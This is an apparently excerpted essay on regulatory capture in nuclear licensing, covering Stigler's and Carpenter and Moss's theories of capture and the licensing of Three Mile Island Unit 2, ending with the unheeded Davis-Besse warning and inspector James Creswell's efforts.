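# Regulatory Capture in Nuclear Licensing after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

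## What an approving regulator does and what regulatory capture means

Before a company may build or run a nuclear power plant, a government regulator has to accept the company's argument that the plant will be safe. Engineers call that argument a safety case, and a system that requires this acceptance in advance is an approval regime. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A captured nuclear regulator may go on issuing licences and inspecting plants, but the public can no longer rely on a licence as evidence that a plant is safe.

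After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission found that American regulators had put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an inquiry created by Japan's parliament reached a similar verdict and called it "regulatory capture". The American commission described much of the same behaviour but didn't base its verdict on that term. Whether the term fits either case depends on what it means, and people use it loosely. In *Corralling Capture*, the law professor Engstrom (2013) called the idea "much-abused" and pleaded for more rigour. The same question now arises about the people who review the safety plans of companies building the most advanced AI systems.

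### How a reactor gets its licence

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, dated July 2020, sets out the steps. The applicant writes a Safety Analysis Report, in which it describes the plant's design and site, analyses a series of hypothetical accidents, and explains which features of the plant would prevent them or limit their effects. The accidents that a plant must be able to withstand to get a licence make up its design basis. The applicant has to prove little about how the plant would handle anything worse.

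NRC staff first check that the application contains enough information to review. They then examine the site's geology and weather, the design, the plant's predicted response to accidents, and the company's technical qualifications and emergency plans, and they question the applicant about gaps in the application. They write their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a body of independent experts, meets with the applicant and the staff and sends its own advice to the five commissioners. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts must also hold a public hearing before a construction permit can be issued.

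Under the older two-step procedure, the applicant then applies for an operating licence with a Final Safety Analysis Report, and the staff and the committee review the plant again. This time a hearing is held only if someone with an interest in the outcome requests it. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. A company that holds a licence is called the licensee, and the NRC oversees its plant for the rest of the plant's working life.

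Two of these steps are changing. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that contested hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application, though the standards for a licence stay the same. In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule that focuses the ACRS on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

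Throughout the process, the regulator works largely from material the applicant produces. When the NRC certifies a standard design for use at several sites, it bases its safety review "primarily on the information submitted by the applicant", according to its own backgrounder. Under a combined licence, the company carries out the inspections and tests that show whether the finished plant matches the approved design, and the Commission verifies that it has done so. An ACRS letter published by the NRC, on the construction permit for a reactor known as KU1, gives a recent example. The staff had concluded that the builders could meet the regulations and the design bases outlined in the applicant's preliminary report. The committee accepted the applicant's use of a new method for deciding which equipment matters most to overall risk.

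A regulator has to rely on the applicant, which designed the plant, ran the tests and holds the data. The regulator can repeat some of the calculations, but it needs the applicant's measurements to do so, and redoing the whole design would take an engineering organisation about as large as the company's own. Reviewers therefore spend most of their effort looking for mistakes in the applicant's argument, and they can catch a wrong number more easily than an accident the applicant never considered. Such an omission can persist once the NRC has certified a design. Nobody can then reopen the settled issues when a company applies for a combined licence, and the agency may change the design only if it broke the regulations in force when it was certified or if adequate protection of the public requires the change.

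### Stigler's theory

Dependence on the industry's information gives the industry a way to influence its regulator. For much of the twentieth century, economists hardly asked why a regulator might go further and serve the industry's interests. They treated regulation as the government's remedy for monopoly, pollution and other market failures. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler attacked that view in "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". As Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although hardly anyone now discusses capture without citing it. Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein had already described agencies that industries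 manipulated, and Stigler added an economic explanation.

George Stigler treated regulation as a product for sale. Private firms lack the state's power to coerce people and want it used to their advantage. They seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products and fixed prices, and offer campaign money, jobs and help getting out the vote in return. The public has less influence because a rule that costs each household a dollar a year, too little to notice, may be worth millions to a handful of companies, which gives them a strong reason to lobby for it.

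Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states set stricter limits on truck weight where railway hauls were short and trucks therefore competed most directly with trains. But Carrigan and Coglianese relay a rival explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that states with long hauls may have been more sparsely populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there. Stigler himself called his figures on occupational licensing "not robust".

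Stigler's method of inference matters more for nuclear licensing. He held that one should infer a regulation's real purpose from who gains by it. In an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, the collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Carpenter shows why this method fails. A perfectly neutral regulator that updates its beliefs as evidence comes in has more data on old, large firms than on newcomers. It is therefore less uncertain about the established firms and gives them more favourable decisions. An outsider mistakes this rational balancing of risk for favouritism. An established reactor builder could enjoy the same advantage without asking for favours.

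Safety rules also fit poorly with a theory in which industries seek regulation, because firms mostly fight such rules. Stigler did allow that government may sometimes thrust regulation upon an industry, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reprints, but he was more interested in rules that keep competitors out. Critics of nuclear regulation nearly always complain that regulators demanded too little of the industry.

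### A definition that someone can test

Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss wanted a definition that covered that complaint but was strict enough to stop people from making it carelessly. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says capture occurs when an industry, by its own "intent and action", turns regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards what the industry wants. This can happen in the text of a law or in the way an agency applies it. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when the result is weaker rules or laxer enforcement, and they think this is now more common than the kind Stigler described.

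Anyone who alleges capture must do three things. First, they must give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could prove wrong. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statute's purpose as the benchmark, which is workable for a nuclear regulator because the law already refers to protecting public health and safety. Second, they must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, they must provide evidence that the industry acted, intended to bring about the change, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited or had a motive is not enough, because coincidence, mistakes or sound policy could also produce a benefit, and every regulated firm has a motive.

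Capture can also be weak or strong. Weak capture reduces the public benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with none. Strong capture reduces that benefit so far that the public would be better served by abolishing the regulation or by replacing both the policy and the agency. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter define capture as weak while *B − K − C* is at least *η* and strong once it drops below, where *B* is the regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the value that capture destroys, and *η* the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. With benefits of 100, costs of 40 and a threshold of zero, capture that destroys 30 is weak and capture that destroys 70 is strong. This definition measures harm to the public rather than industry control of the regulator, so an agency that served only the industry could in principle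 still be weakly captured, if its rules happened to do more good than harm. When strong capture is corrosive, Carpenter and Moss favour replacing the regulator, because repealing the rules would give the industry what it wanted.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that they can hardly name a case that meets it beyond dispute. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control the entry of American airlines, but even there they find industry action and intent hard to prove. They accept that their definition may miss some real cases and defend it by arguing that false diagnoses are currently far more common. That trade-off is reasonable for scholars but less comfortable for people living near a reactor, because a failure to prove capture leaves open whether the regulator is doing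 its job.

### Cultural capture

Much of the influence that outsiders suspect involves no bribe or threat. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) uses the term cultural capture for a regulator's adoption of the industry's outlook through shared identity, status and relationships. People trust members of their own group more readily. Swiss officers in training put more trust in men from their own platoon, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. People also defer to status even when it means nothing. In one experiment, players offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" more or less at random. People also care what the colleagues they see every day think of them.

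Kwak writes about banking, and he tells a story from 2010, when staff who were setting up a new consumer agency visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

The experiments make the mechanism plausible, but none of them measured a regulator at work, and the stakes in most of them were small. Kwak expects the mechanism to matter most where the issues are complex and the agency has little capacity to study them. People who cannot settle a technical dispute on its merits rely on how much they trust whoever is arguing. Reactor licensing fits that description well, given how much of the evidence comes from the applicant.

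Kwak says that cultural capture need not be capture in the strict sense, because regulators who have absorbed the industry's view may hold a defensible opinion about what is good for the public. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that cultural capture is very hard to identify in practice, since any regulatory decision has several sufficient explanations. Carpenter and Moss would want the same proof as for other kinds of capture, namely that firms deliberately set out to shape the regulator's thinking for their own benefit and that the public was harmed as a result.

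### Failures that look like capture

Regulators also fail for reasons other than capture. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, written soon after Fukushima, distinguished capture from a lack of resources and from mismanagement or poor technical expertise, and added that real failures usually combine them. An agency with too few inspectors will miss problems, and so will one with plenty of inspectors but an outdated method of estimating risk. In both cases the industry saves money without having to influence the regulator.

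Honest error also belongs on the list. Kwak points out that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, because policies are bets. A regulator can review a design carefully, accept a small risk on the best evidence available, and be unlucky. It should be judged by what it knew, or could have known, when it decided.

Pressure to favour an industry can also come from politicians. Moss and Carpenter cite research on the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore drilling regulator that became a standard example of capture after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Some of the pressure in the industry's favour came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that may have been incompatible. The nuclear counterpart is the dual mandate, under which one body has to promote an industry and regulate its safety. A lenient regulator with a dual mandate may be doing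 roughly what the legislature asked of it. But if the industry lobbied the legislature for that arrangement, capture is again a possible explanation, since Carpenter and Moss's definition covers the making of laws as well as their application.

A regulator may also rely on the industry because the alternatives are worse. Moss and Carpenter summarise a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which regulators of a complex activity need specialised information from the firms. The results can favour business even when the regulators pursue the public interest, but the public may still be better off than under a complete ban or no regulation.

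### One withdrawn rule

Suppose engineers at a nuclear regulator calculate that a single cable fire could disable both sets of a plant's cooling pumps. They propose a rule requiring every licensee to install fire barriers between the cables, at $20 million per plant. The industry's trade association objects that the engineers have overstated the risk and that the barriers cost too much. Six months later, the regulator drops the proposal. Many people would immediately call this capture, because the industry had a motive to oppose the rule, objected to it and benefited when it was dropped.

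The withdrawal would not be capture if the association had attached test results showing that the cables burn far more slowly than the engineers assumed, and an independent laboratory had confirmed them. The regulator would then have changed its mind for a good reason, and if the tests later proved misleading in a way nobody could have foreseen, it would have made an honest error. If the agency's only fire specialist had retired before anyone could check the association's figures, the cause would be a lack of resources and expertise. If a minister worried about electricity prices had ordered the withdrawal before the association wrote its letter, the cause would be political, unless the industry had met the minister first.

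Now suppose that investigators find different documents. The law requires adequate protection against fire, and according to the regulator's own analysis, which nobody has refuted, the plants lack it. The agency withdrew the rule without any new technical finding. An internal memo shows that the association accepted the engineers' figures but planned to defeat the rule by threatening years of litigation and offering the official in charge a job. The official's notes give the threat as the reason for the withdrawal. The memo establishes intent, and the notes connect the industry's action to the result. Even so, one dropped rule is not a "consistent or repeated" pattern. The investigators would still need to find the same sequence in other decisions and check whether the agency abandons rules just as often when the industry has not objected.

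In the hardest version, nobody threatens the official or offers him a job. He once trained with the association's chief engineer, trusts him, and takes his word that the risk is small without asking to see the tests. The engineer also believes the risk is small. Cultural capture explains the decision well, and the plants are just as exposed to fire as in the case with the memo. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, however, this is capture only if the industry deliberately cultivated that trust to get weaker rules at the public's expense. Neither man may have written down anything that would show whether it did.

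## How Three Mile Island Unit 2 was licensed

Officials at the first American nuclear regulator could openly favor the industry's growth because promoting it was part of their job. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making nuclear weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. The last two duties gave the AEC a dual mandate as both promoter and regulator. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010), who were then the NRC's own historians, conclude that the AEC's duties proved incompatible within a single agency.

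Much of the early pressure to build came from Washington. Federal officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. Utilities doubted that it would soon be profitable and worried about accidents. By August 1955, only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for plants. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, found this too slow. In 1956 two of them introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and Congress narrowly rejected it. The AEC wanted private companies to build the plants, and now had to show that they would. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, had warned in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

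This history counts against calling the dual mandate itself a product of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Congress combined the two duties mainly for Cold War reasons. Companies asked Congress in 1953 to relax the secrecy rules that kept them out of the field, but asking for technical data is very different from asking for a lenient safety regulator.

### The Fermi permit of 1956

The first serious test came in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build the reactor later known as Fermi. The site was at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that produces new fuel as it runs, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The ACRS, the panel of outside experts that still advises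 the NRC, told the AEC that it didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could answer its questions on the proposed schedule.

When a congressman accused the industry of making no progress, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend the ceremony, although his agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed what the ACRS had concluded. The Joint Committee demanded the report, and the AEC offered to provide it only if the committee kept it confidential. When the governor of Michigan asked for a copy, the AEC refused.

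The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the ACRS because the company had promised tests that would answer the committee's questions. On 2 August 1956 the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to show that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit without being satisfied about safety, but said that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program".

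Vance's words and the chairman's exchange in Congress suggest that the commissioners overruled their experts because they wanted to prove to Congress that their programme was working, and the company's reactor was the proof they had. Without that evidence, the vote might suggest capture, since it favoured the company. Walker and Wellock find that the AEC took safety seriously but regarded industrial growth as the more immediate need. The AEC also found it easier to assume that scientists would eventually answer the safety questions than that companies would build reactors.

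The dispute led to reform. The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting promotion from regulation but advised against it, mainly because they expected a purely regulatory agency to have trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress instead gave the ACRS a basis in law in 1957, made its reports on licensing cases public, and required public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they came attached to the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would provide $500 million of accident insurance for each reactor on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The industry had pressed hard for the insurance, and a General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that without it his company would stop work on a plant it was already building. Stigler's theory explains this kind of subsidy well, but the same statute also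 made licensing more open, so the industry's lobbying did not lead to weaker safety review in this case.

Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC and gave regulation to the new NRC. The NRC began work in 1975 with largely the same staff. Four years later, one of its commissioners still thought the agency "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The remark appears in the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny.

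### The accident

Three Mile Island lies in the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, and Unit 2 was the newer of its two reactors. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Their instruments also showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, so the operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. For more than two hours they did not recognise that the reactor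 was losing its coolant. The water around the upper part of the core boiled away, and about half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared eight of the many reports on these events. According to its *Three Mile Island* (1980), most investigators blamed a combination of equipment faults, poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its approach to safety. Ignorance therefore explains only part of what went wrong, and the rest depends on how a plant could get through ten years of review with weaknesses that its reviewers already knew about.

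### Ten years of review

Unit 2's owners applied for a construction permit in April 1968, and the AEC granted it in November 1969. The NRC issued the operating licence in February 1978 with 14 safety questions, or "open items", unresolved.

The Kemeny Commission's numbered findings on licensing start with the construction permit. A separate staff report by its Chief Counsel starts earlier, with private talks between companies and the regulator's staff before the companies applied. The Commission's members did not necessarily endorse that report, so it has less authority than their findings. Such talks have a legitimate use, because they spare both sides a hopeless application, but they also let a company and the regulator's staff settle part of the argument before anyone else can hear it.

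Outsiders came late to the process. The economist Linda Cohen studied it in her doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (Cohen, 1979), which examined 116 reactors whose owners had applied for permits between 1966 and 1974. She submitted the thesis in September 1978, six months before the accident, so the accident could not have influenced her account. She describes a process in which a company ordered its reactor before applying for a permit. The regulator announced a public hearing only after its staff and the ACRS had finished their reviews. By then the company had chosen a design and the staff had accepted it.

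At the construction stage, the company did not have to submit complete plans. The full safety review took place when it applied for the operating licence, and the Kemeny Commission found that by then a company had typically spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. If a company has borrowed $500 million at 8 per cent, and reviewers ask for a $2 million change that delays the opening by a year, the company pays another $40 million in interest, so the change costs 21 times as much as it would have at the design stage. The company also has to buy the electricity the plant would have produced that year. Reviewers who understand this will want a much stronger reason before they order the change.

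Reactor designs were changing quickly in the 1950s, and the AEC used the two-step procedure so that construction could start while it investigated the remaining questions. Walker and Wellock report that AEC officials knew this approach was open to dispute but saw no other way to develop nuclear power rapidly. Cohen adds that some features of the plants in her sample were experimental, or depended on other parts of the plant that nobody could assess until they were finished. The Kemeny Commission found only that economic considerations "may" influence the final review, and it did not name any change to Unit 2 that reviewers had wanted but gave up because of the cost.

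The law allowed interested parties, including members of the public, to take part in licensing cases as intervenors, and they often did. They contested seven of the eight construction permits in Cohen's sample that the AEC issued in 1969, the year of Unit 2's permit. Cohen found no sign that intervenors could force any major change in a plant's design. They could cause delays, and the delays from some kinds of challenge added up to 10 per cent to a plant's cost.

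Money was one obstacle, because full participation in a construction case required lawyers, expert witnesses and extensive written questions, at an estimated cost of several hundred thousand dollars. In 1974 a North Carolina group opposing a Duke Power plant agreed to an expedited hearing without knowing that this would exclude all evidence that was not accepted fact. The group could not present any of the journal articles on radiation it had collected.

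The rules on what a hearing could cover were a more basic obstacle. Licensing boards checked a plant against the existing regulations, and nobody could challenge those regulations in a licensing case except in very unusual circumstances. The longest delays arose where intervenors attacked the rules on emergencies, and the boards consistently refused to consider catastrophic accidents. An outsider who suspected that the NRC was asking applicants to analyse the wrong accidents had to raise this in a separate rule-making, which might affect a plant years later or not at all.

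Cohen's results also suggest that licensing was not entirely comfortable for the industry. Companies complained bitterly about the delays, and in 1977 supporters of nuclear power in Congress proposed to limit what intervenors could contest. If the industry had controlled its regulator, it would presumably have been spared these delays and their cost. But the hearings made plants more expensive without making major changes to their design, so the industry's complaints are poor evidence that the public was getting a demanding safety review.

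### How a question became generic

The ACRS had better access than any intervenor. It reviewed every application, could ask any question, and was the only body independent of the NRC's staff that regularly examined safety questions. In 1976, during the operating-licence review of Unit 2, it recommended further study of possible accidents, including improbable ones, before the plant began commercial operation. The NRC's staff classified this as a generic issue, meaning a safety problem that affects several plants, which allowed the NRC to finish licensing individual plants without solving it. Unit 2 received its licence two years later with the question unanswered.

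The committee had asked for the kind of study that might have covered a stuck valve combined with other failures. Nobody can know whether the study would have identified the sequence that occurred in March 1979, or whether the owners would have changed anything as a result.

If 30 plants have the same type of pump, one good investigation is better than 30 hurried ones, and it would be odd to hold up only the plant next in line for a licence. But labelling a problem generic also removed the deadline for solving it. While an unanswered question held up a licence, the company lost money every day and had a strong reason to help answer it. Once the NRC had moved the question elsewhere, the company no longer lost money by waiting. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had left generic problems unresolved for many years, and gave as an example the possibility that the control rods would fail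 to shut down a reactor after a routine disturbance.

The ACRS could do little to keep its question under consideration. Its members worked part-time, met briefly each month, and had a very small staff, so they depended on the NRC's staff to follow up their concerns. The people who had relabelled the question were therefore responsible for pursuing it. Members also tended to concentrate on their own specialities, so the committee's review of a plant was fragmented.

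The NRC's commissioners did not step in either. In 1956 their predecessors at the AEC had argued over the Fermi permit and voted on it themselves. The NRC's commissioners handed most of their judicial duties to an appeal board and decided only about a quarter of licensing cases. The Kemeny Commission thought even that figure overstated their involvement, because it included minor matters and export decisions. The commissioners had also adopted unnecessarily strict rules against private contact on pending cases, which were meant to keep them impartial but helped cut them off from the licensing process. One commissioner told Congress that the agency's leaders had given the staff too little guidance on safety.

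In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) quotes an NRC spokesperson who said in 1984 that the agency had created generic safety issues "deliberately as an accommodation to the nuclear power industry". POGO is an advocacy group that was attacking the NRC at the time, and a spokesperson's remark several years after the event is weak evidence of why officials adopted a practice. Even if the quotation is accurate, it shows only that the regulator meant to help the industry. Carpenter and Moss would still ask what the industry had done to bring that about.

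### The relief valve and the block valve

The accidents that applicants did have to analyse were too simple. According to the Kemeny Commission, the NRC required them to analyse the failure of one component or system, but not two independent failures. This limit made the task manageable, because a plant with 1,000 important components has 1,000 possible single failures but 499,500 possible pairs, many of them harmless or extremely unlikely. But a plant can cope with each failure on its own and still be unable to cope with a particular pair. At Unit 2 the relief valve stuck open after the feedwater pumps had stopped, and the operators then cut back the emergency cooling.

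The NRC also concentrated on equipment that it classified as "safety-related". Other equipment could escape review during licensing. It did not have to meet the NRC's design criteria, have a backup, or be testable, and NRC inspectors ordinarily did not look at it. The NRC had no precise criteria for classifying equipment as safety-related, and the utility made the first choice, subject to the agency's approval.

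Unit 2 had a pilot-operated relief valve, which opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, and a block valve in the same line, which could shut off the flow if the relief valve failed to close. Neither valve was classified as "safety-related", in each case because the other valve was there. This reasoning makes some sense if the other valve is known to be reliable, but applying it to both valves left them both outside the strict review, so nobody had to establish that either was reliable.

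Invented numbers can illustrate the error. Suppose the relief valve sticks open once in every 50 times it opens, and the block valve fails to close once in every 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both valves fail once in 5,000 openings. But the block valve helps only if an operator realises that there is a leak and closes it. If operators overlook half of the leaks, a leak continues about once in every 100 openings, roughly 50 times as often as the valve failure rates alone would imply. A reviewer who considers only the two valves will miss the main weakness in this example, which is that operators may not know the relief valve is stuck open.

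The NRC was badly placed to notice this. The Kemeny Commission found that no identifiable office in the agency examined a plant's overall design, including how its major systems affected one another, and that none specifically studied how people and machines worked together. People at the NRC and in the industry knew that outdated control rooms could seriously handicap operators in an accident, yet the NRC kept licensing new plants that had them. Companies had learned to treat compliance with the regulations as proof of safe operation. Unit 2's owners could comply fully without asking how their operators would know that the relief valve was open.

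None of this required anyone to lobby for a weaker rule. Because the utility proposed the categories, it could keep equipment out of review, and it had a motive to do so because that saved money. But the Commission did not accuse the owners in its finding of abusing the choice. An honest engineer who looked at one valve at a time could have classified the equipment the same way. The fault in the method would have been just as dangerous under a regulator with no ties to the industry.

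### Old plants and new rules

Reviewers sometimes found that a requirement needed improving. The NRC then had to decide whether to backfit, meaning apply the improved requirement to plants already built or under construction. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC usually did not systematically review, plant by plant, whether to do so.

In 1975 the NRC issued a Standard Review Plan, which set out what its staff should look for in an application, but decided not to apply it to plants that had received construction permits before 1 September of that year. Unit 2 was exempt because it had received its permit in 1969, even though the NRC did not license it to operate until more than two years after the cut-off.

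One of the newer requirements concerned the containment building, which has to be sealed in an accident to keep radioactive material inside. The plan called for more than one kind of signal to trigger the sealing. Unit 2's building was sealed only when the pressure inside rose more than 4 pounds per square inch, several hours after the accident began. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, thought the agency would probably have extended this requirement to plants like Unit 2 if it had considered the new requirements one by one. The Commission added that the delay in sealing had little effect on the small releases of radioactive material.

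The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a congressional committee that the agency had not imposed stricter emergency planning requirements on plants already in operation because it had to balance costs against safety. The committee looked into those costs and found no significant burden on the utilities. The NRC may simply have estimated badly, but Hendrie's explanation is also consistent with cultural capture, since officials who share the industry's worry about expense may not check whether it is justified.

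### The instruments the industry opposed

The clearest case of the industry influencing a safety requirement concerns instruments to help operators diagnose and control an accident. The NRC considered requiring more of these instruments as early as 1975. The industry opposed the requirement through its trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, and the Kemeny Commission found that this opposition delayed it.

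One of the association's objections was that the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, the very unlikely but very destructive events outside the design basis. Cohen notes that the regulator had for years ignored these accidents in the public part of licensing. The association's argument was consistent with the existing rules, since the regulator did not require plants to survive such accidents and so had no clear reason to require instruments for measuring them. But operators most need instruments during accidents the designers did not expect, and gauges designed to work only in expected accidents would be of little use then.

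On 28 March 1979, Unit 2's core had thermocouples to measure temperature, but no instrument in the control room displayed the full range of their readings. The Commission found that this contributed to the operators' confusion when they tried to reduce the cooling system's pressure quickly, but it did not find that better instruments would have saved the core.

This episode comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything else in the licensing of Unit 2. The industry tried to stop or postpone the requirement, and an official inquiry concluded that its opposition caused a delay. The public benefit of better information during an accident is also hard to dispute. But two parts of the proof are missing. The association may have sincerely believed that the instruments were unnecessary, and any regulatory system allows a company to argue openly against a costly proposal. More importantly,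 one delayed requirement does not establish a pattern.

### Licensed with 14 open items

In February 1978 the NRC gave Unit 2 its operating licence with the 14 items still open. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC commonly licensed plants before it had settled every safety question. The AEC had similarly allowed construction of the Fermi reactor to begin on the promise of later answers, but the Fermi permit did not allow the company to run the reactor.

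After licensing, responsibility for a plant was supposed to pass from the NRC's Division of Project Management to its Division of Operating Reactors, which had the technical expertise to supervise running plants. Operating Reactors could refuse to accept a plant with many open items. This was a reasonable way to press colleagues to finish their work, but the plant could keep running in the meantime. A plant caught between the divisions was in what the Commission called regulatory "limbo" and got too little attention from either. Unit 2 was still in limbo when its relief valve stuck open, 13 months after the plant received its licence.

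Inspectors might have filled the gap, but they relied heavily on the utility's own records. The Commission did not identify a fault that one of the divisions would have caught if it had taken charge, and there is no sign that the industry arranged the dispute. The NRC nevertheless let the owners run the plant and sell its electricity while the 14 questions remained unanswered.

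## The unheeded warning from Davis-Besse and the Kemeny Commission's verdict

On the evening of 24 September 1977, less than five months before the NRC licensed Unit 2, a very similar accident began at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the water level and shut off the emergency cooling. The accident did little harm, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island about the mistake before the same sequence began there eighteen months later.

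### Twenty-one minutes at Davis-Besse

The reactor was running at 9.5 per cent of full power and was not generating electricity. At 9.34 p.m. a false signal caused a control system to close a valve that supplied water to one of the steam generators, where heat from the reactor turns water into steam. About a minute later, the low water level in that generator made the same system close the main steam valves. The reactor had lost its normal way of getting rid of heat, so the water in its cooling system warmed and expanded, and the pressure rose.

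The relief valve opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch. It should have stayed open until the pressure fell to 2,205, but a relay was missing from its control circuit, so it opened and closed every time the pressure crossed 2,255. It did this nine times in quick succession. The strain broke part of the mechanism, and the valve stuck open on the tenth opening. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about two minutes into the event. A minute later the pressure had dropped to 1,620, and the high-pressure injection pumps started automatically to replace the lost water.

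After about six minutes the pressure had fallen so far that some of the water in the cooling system boiled into steam. The steam took up more room than the water had and pushed liquid into the pressurizer. The level there climbed back to about 310 inches, its earlier peak, while water was still escaping through the open valve. The operators took the high level to mean that the system had plenty of water and stopped the injection pumps.

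At about 14 minutes, the operators noticed that one steam generator had run dry because its auxiliary pump was turning too slowly, and they refilled it. At about 21 minutes, they discovered the open relief valve and closed the block valve. By then the pressure had fallen to 875 psi.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island. He has an obvious reason to defend operators who stopped the pumps, since his own crew had done it. But two crews at different companies made the same error with the same type of reactor, so individual carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

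Davis-Besse avoided serious damage for two reasons. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the amount depends largely on the power level at which the reactor has been running. Davis-Besse had been running at less than a tenth of its full power, whereas Unit 2 was close to full power when its accident began. Derivan's crew also found the open valve in 21 minutes, compared with more than two hours at Unit 2.

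### What the NRC did with the warning

The NRC told the industry about the event that December in *Current Events* (1977), a compilation of incidents it published so that plants could learn from one another. NRC staff described the failure at Davis-Besse almost minute by minute, including the missing relay and the slow pump, but did not mention that the operators had stopped the injection pumps. They added that, apart from the listed malfunctions, the plant had "functioned as designed" and the public had been in no danger.

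The NRC filed the Davis-Besse event under "Valve malfunctions". The same issue used the heading "Operator error" for an incident at Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska. An operator there had skipped a step in a routine test and sprayed about 3,300 gallons of water into the containment building. Two faulty valves also contributed to that incident, so the NRC was willing to blame operators in print, even for an event with minor consequences. A manager who read the Davis-Besse entry would have known to check for a missing relay, but not to ask whether the plant's own operators would shut off the injection pumps.

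The NRC cited only the licensee's event report and a supplement to it in its account of Davis-Besse, and it repeated the manufacturer's conclusion that the loss of pressure fell within limits the manufacturer had already analysed. Nothing suggests that anyone hid the operators' action on purpose. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC persistently assumed that equipment kept plants safe, and so neglected the people who could defeat it. That assumption would explain why the NRC looked no further after finding three broken parts.

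Other NRC staff, at various levels, pointed out that operators who relied on the pressurizer level could be confused, but the agency's major offices worked independently and exchanged little information, and the matter "fell between the cracks". In 1978 James Creswell, an inspector in the NRC's Midwestern region, questioned the operators' decision to stop the pumps. His efforts produced no action for about five months. He then took his concern straight to the commissioners, as the NRC's "open-door policy" allowed employees to do. Two of them thought it serious enough to pursue and met him one week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

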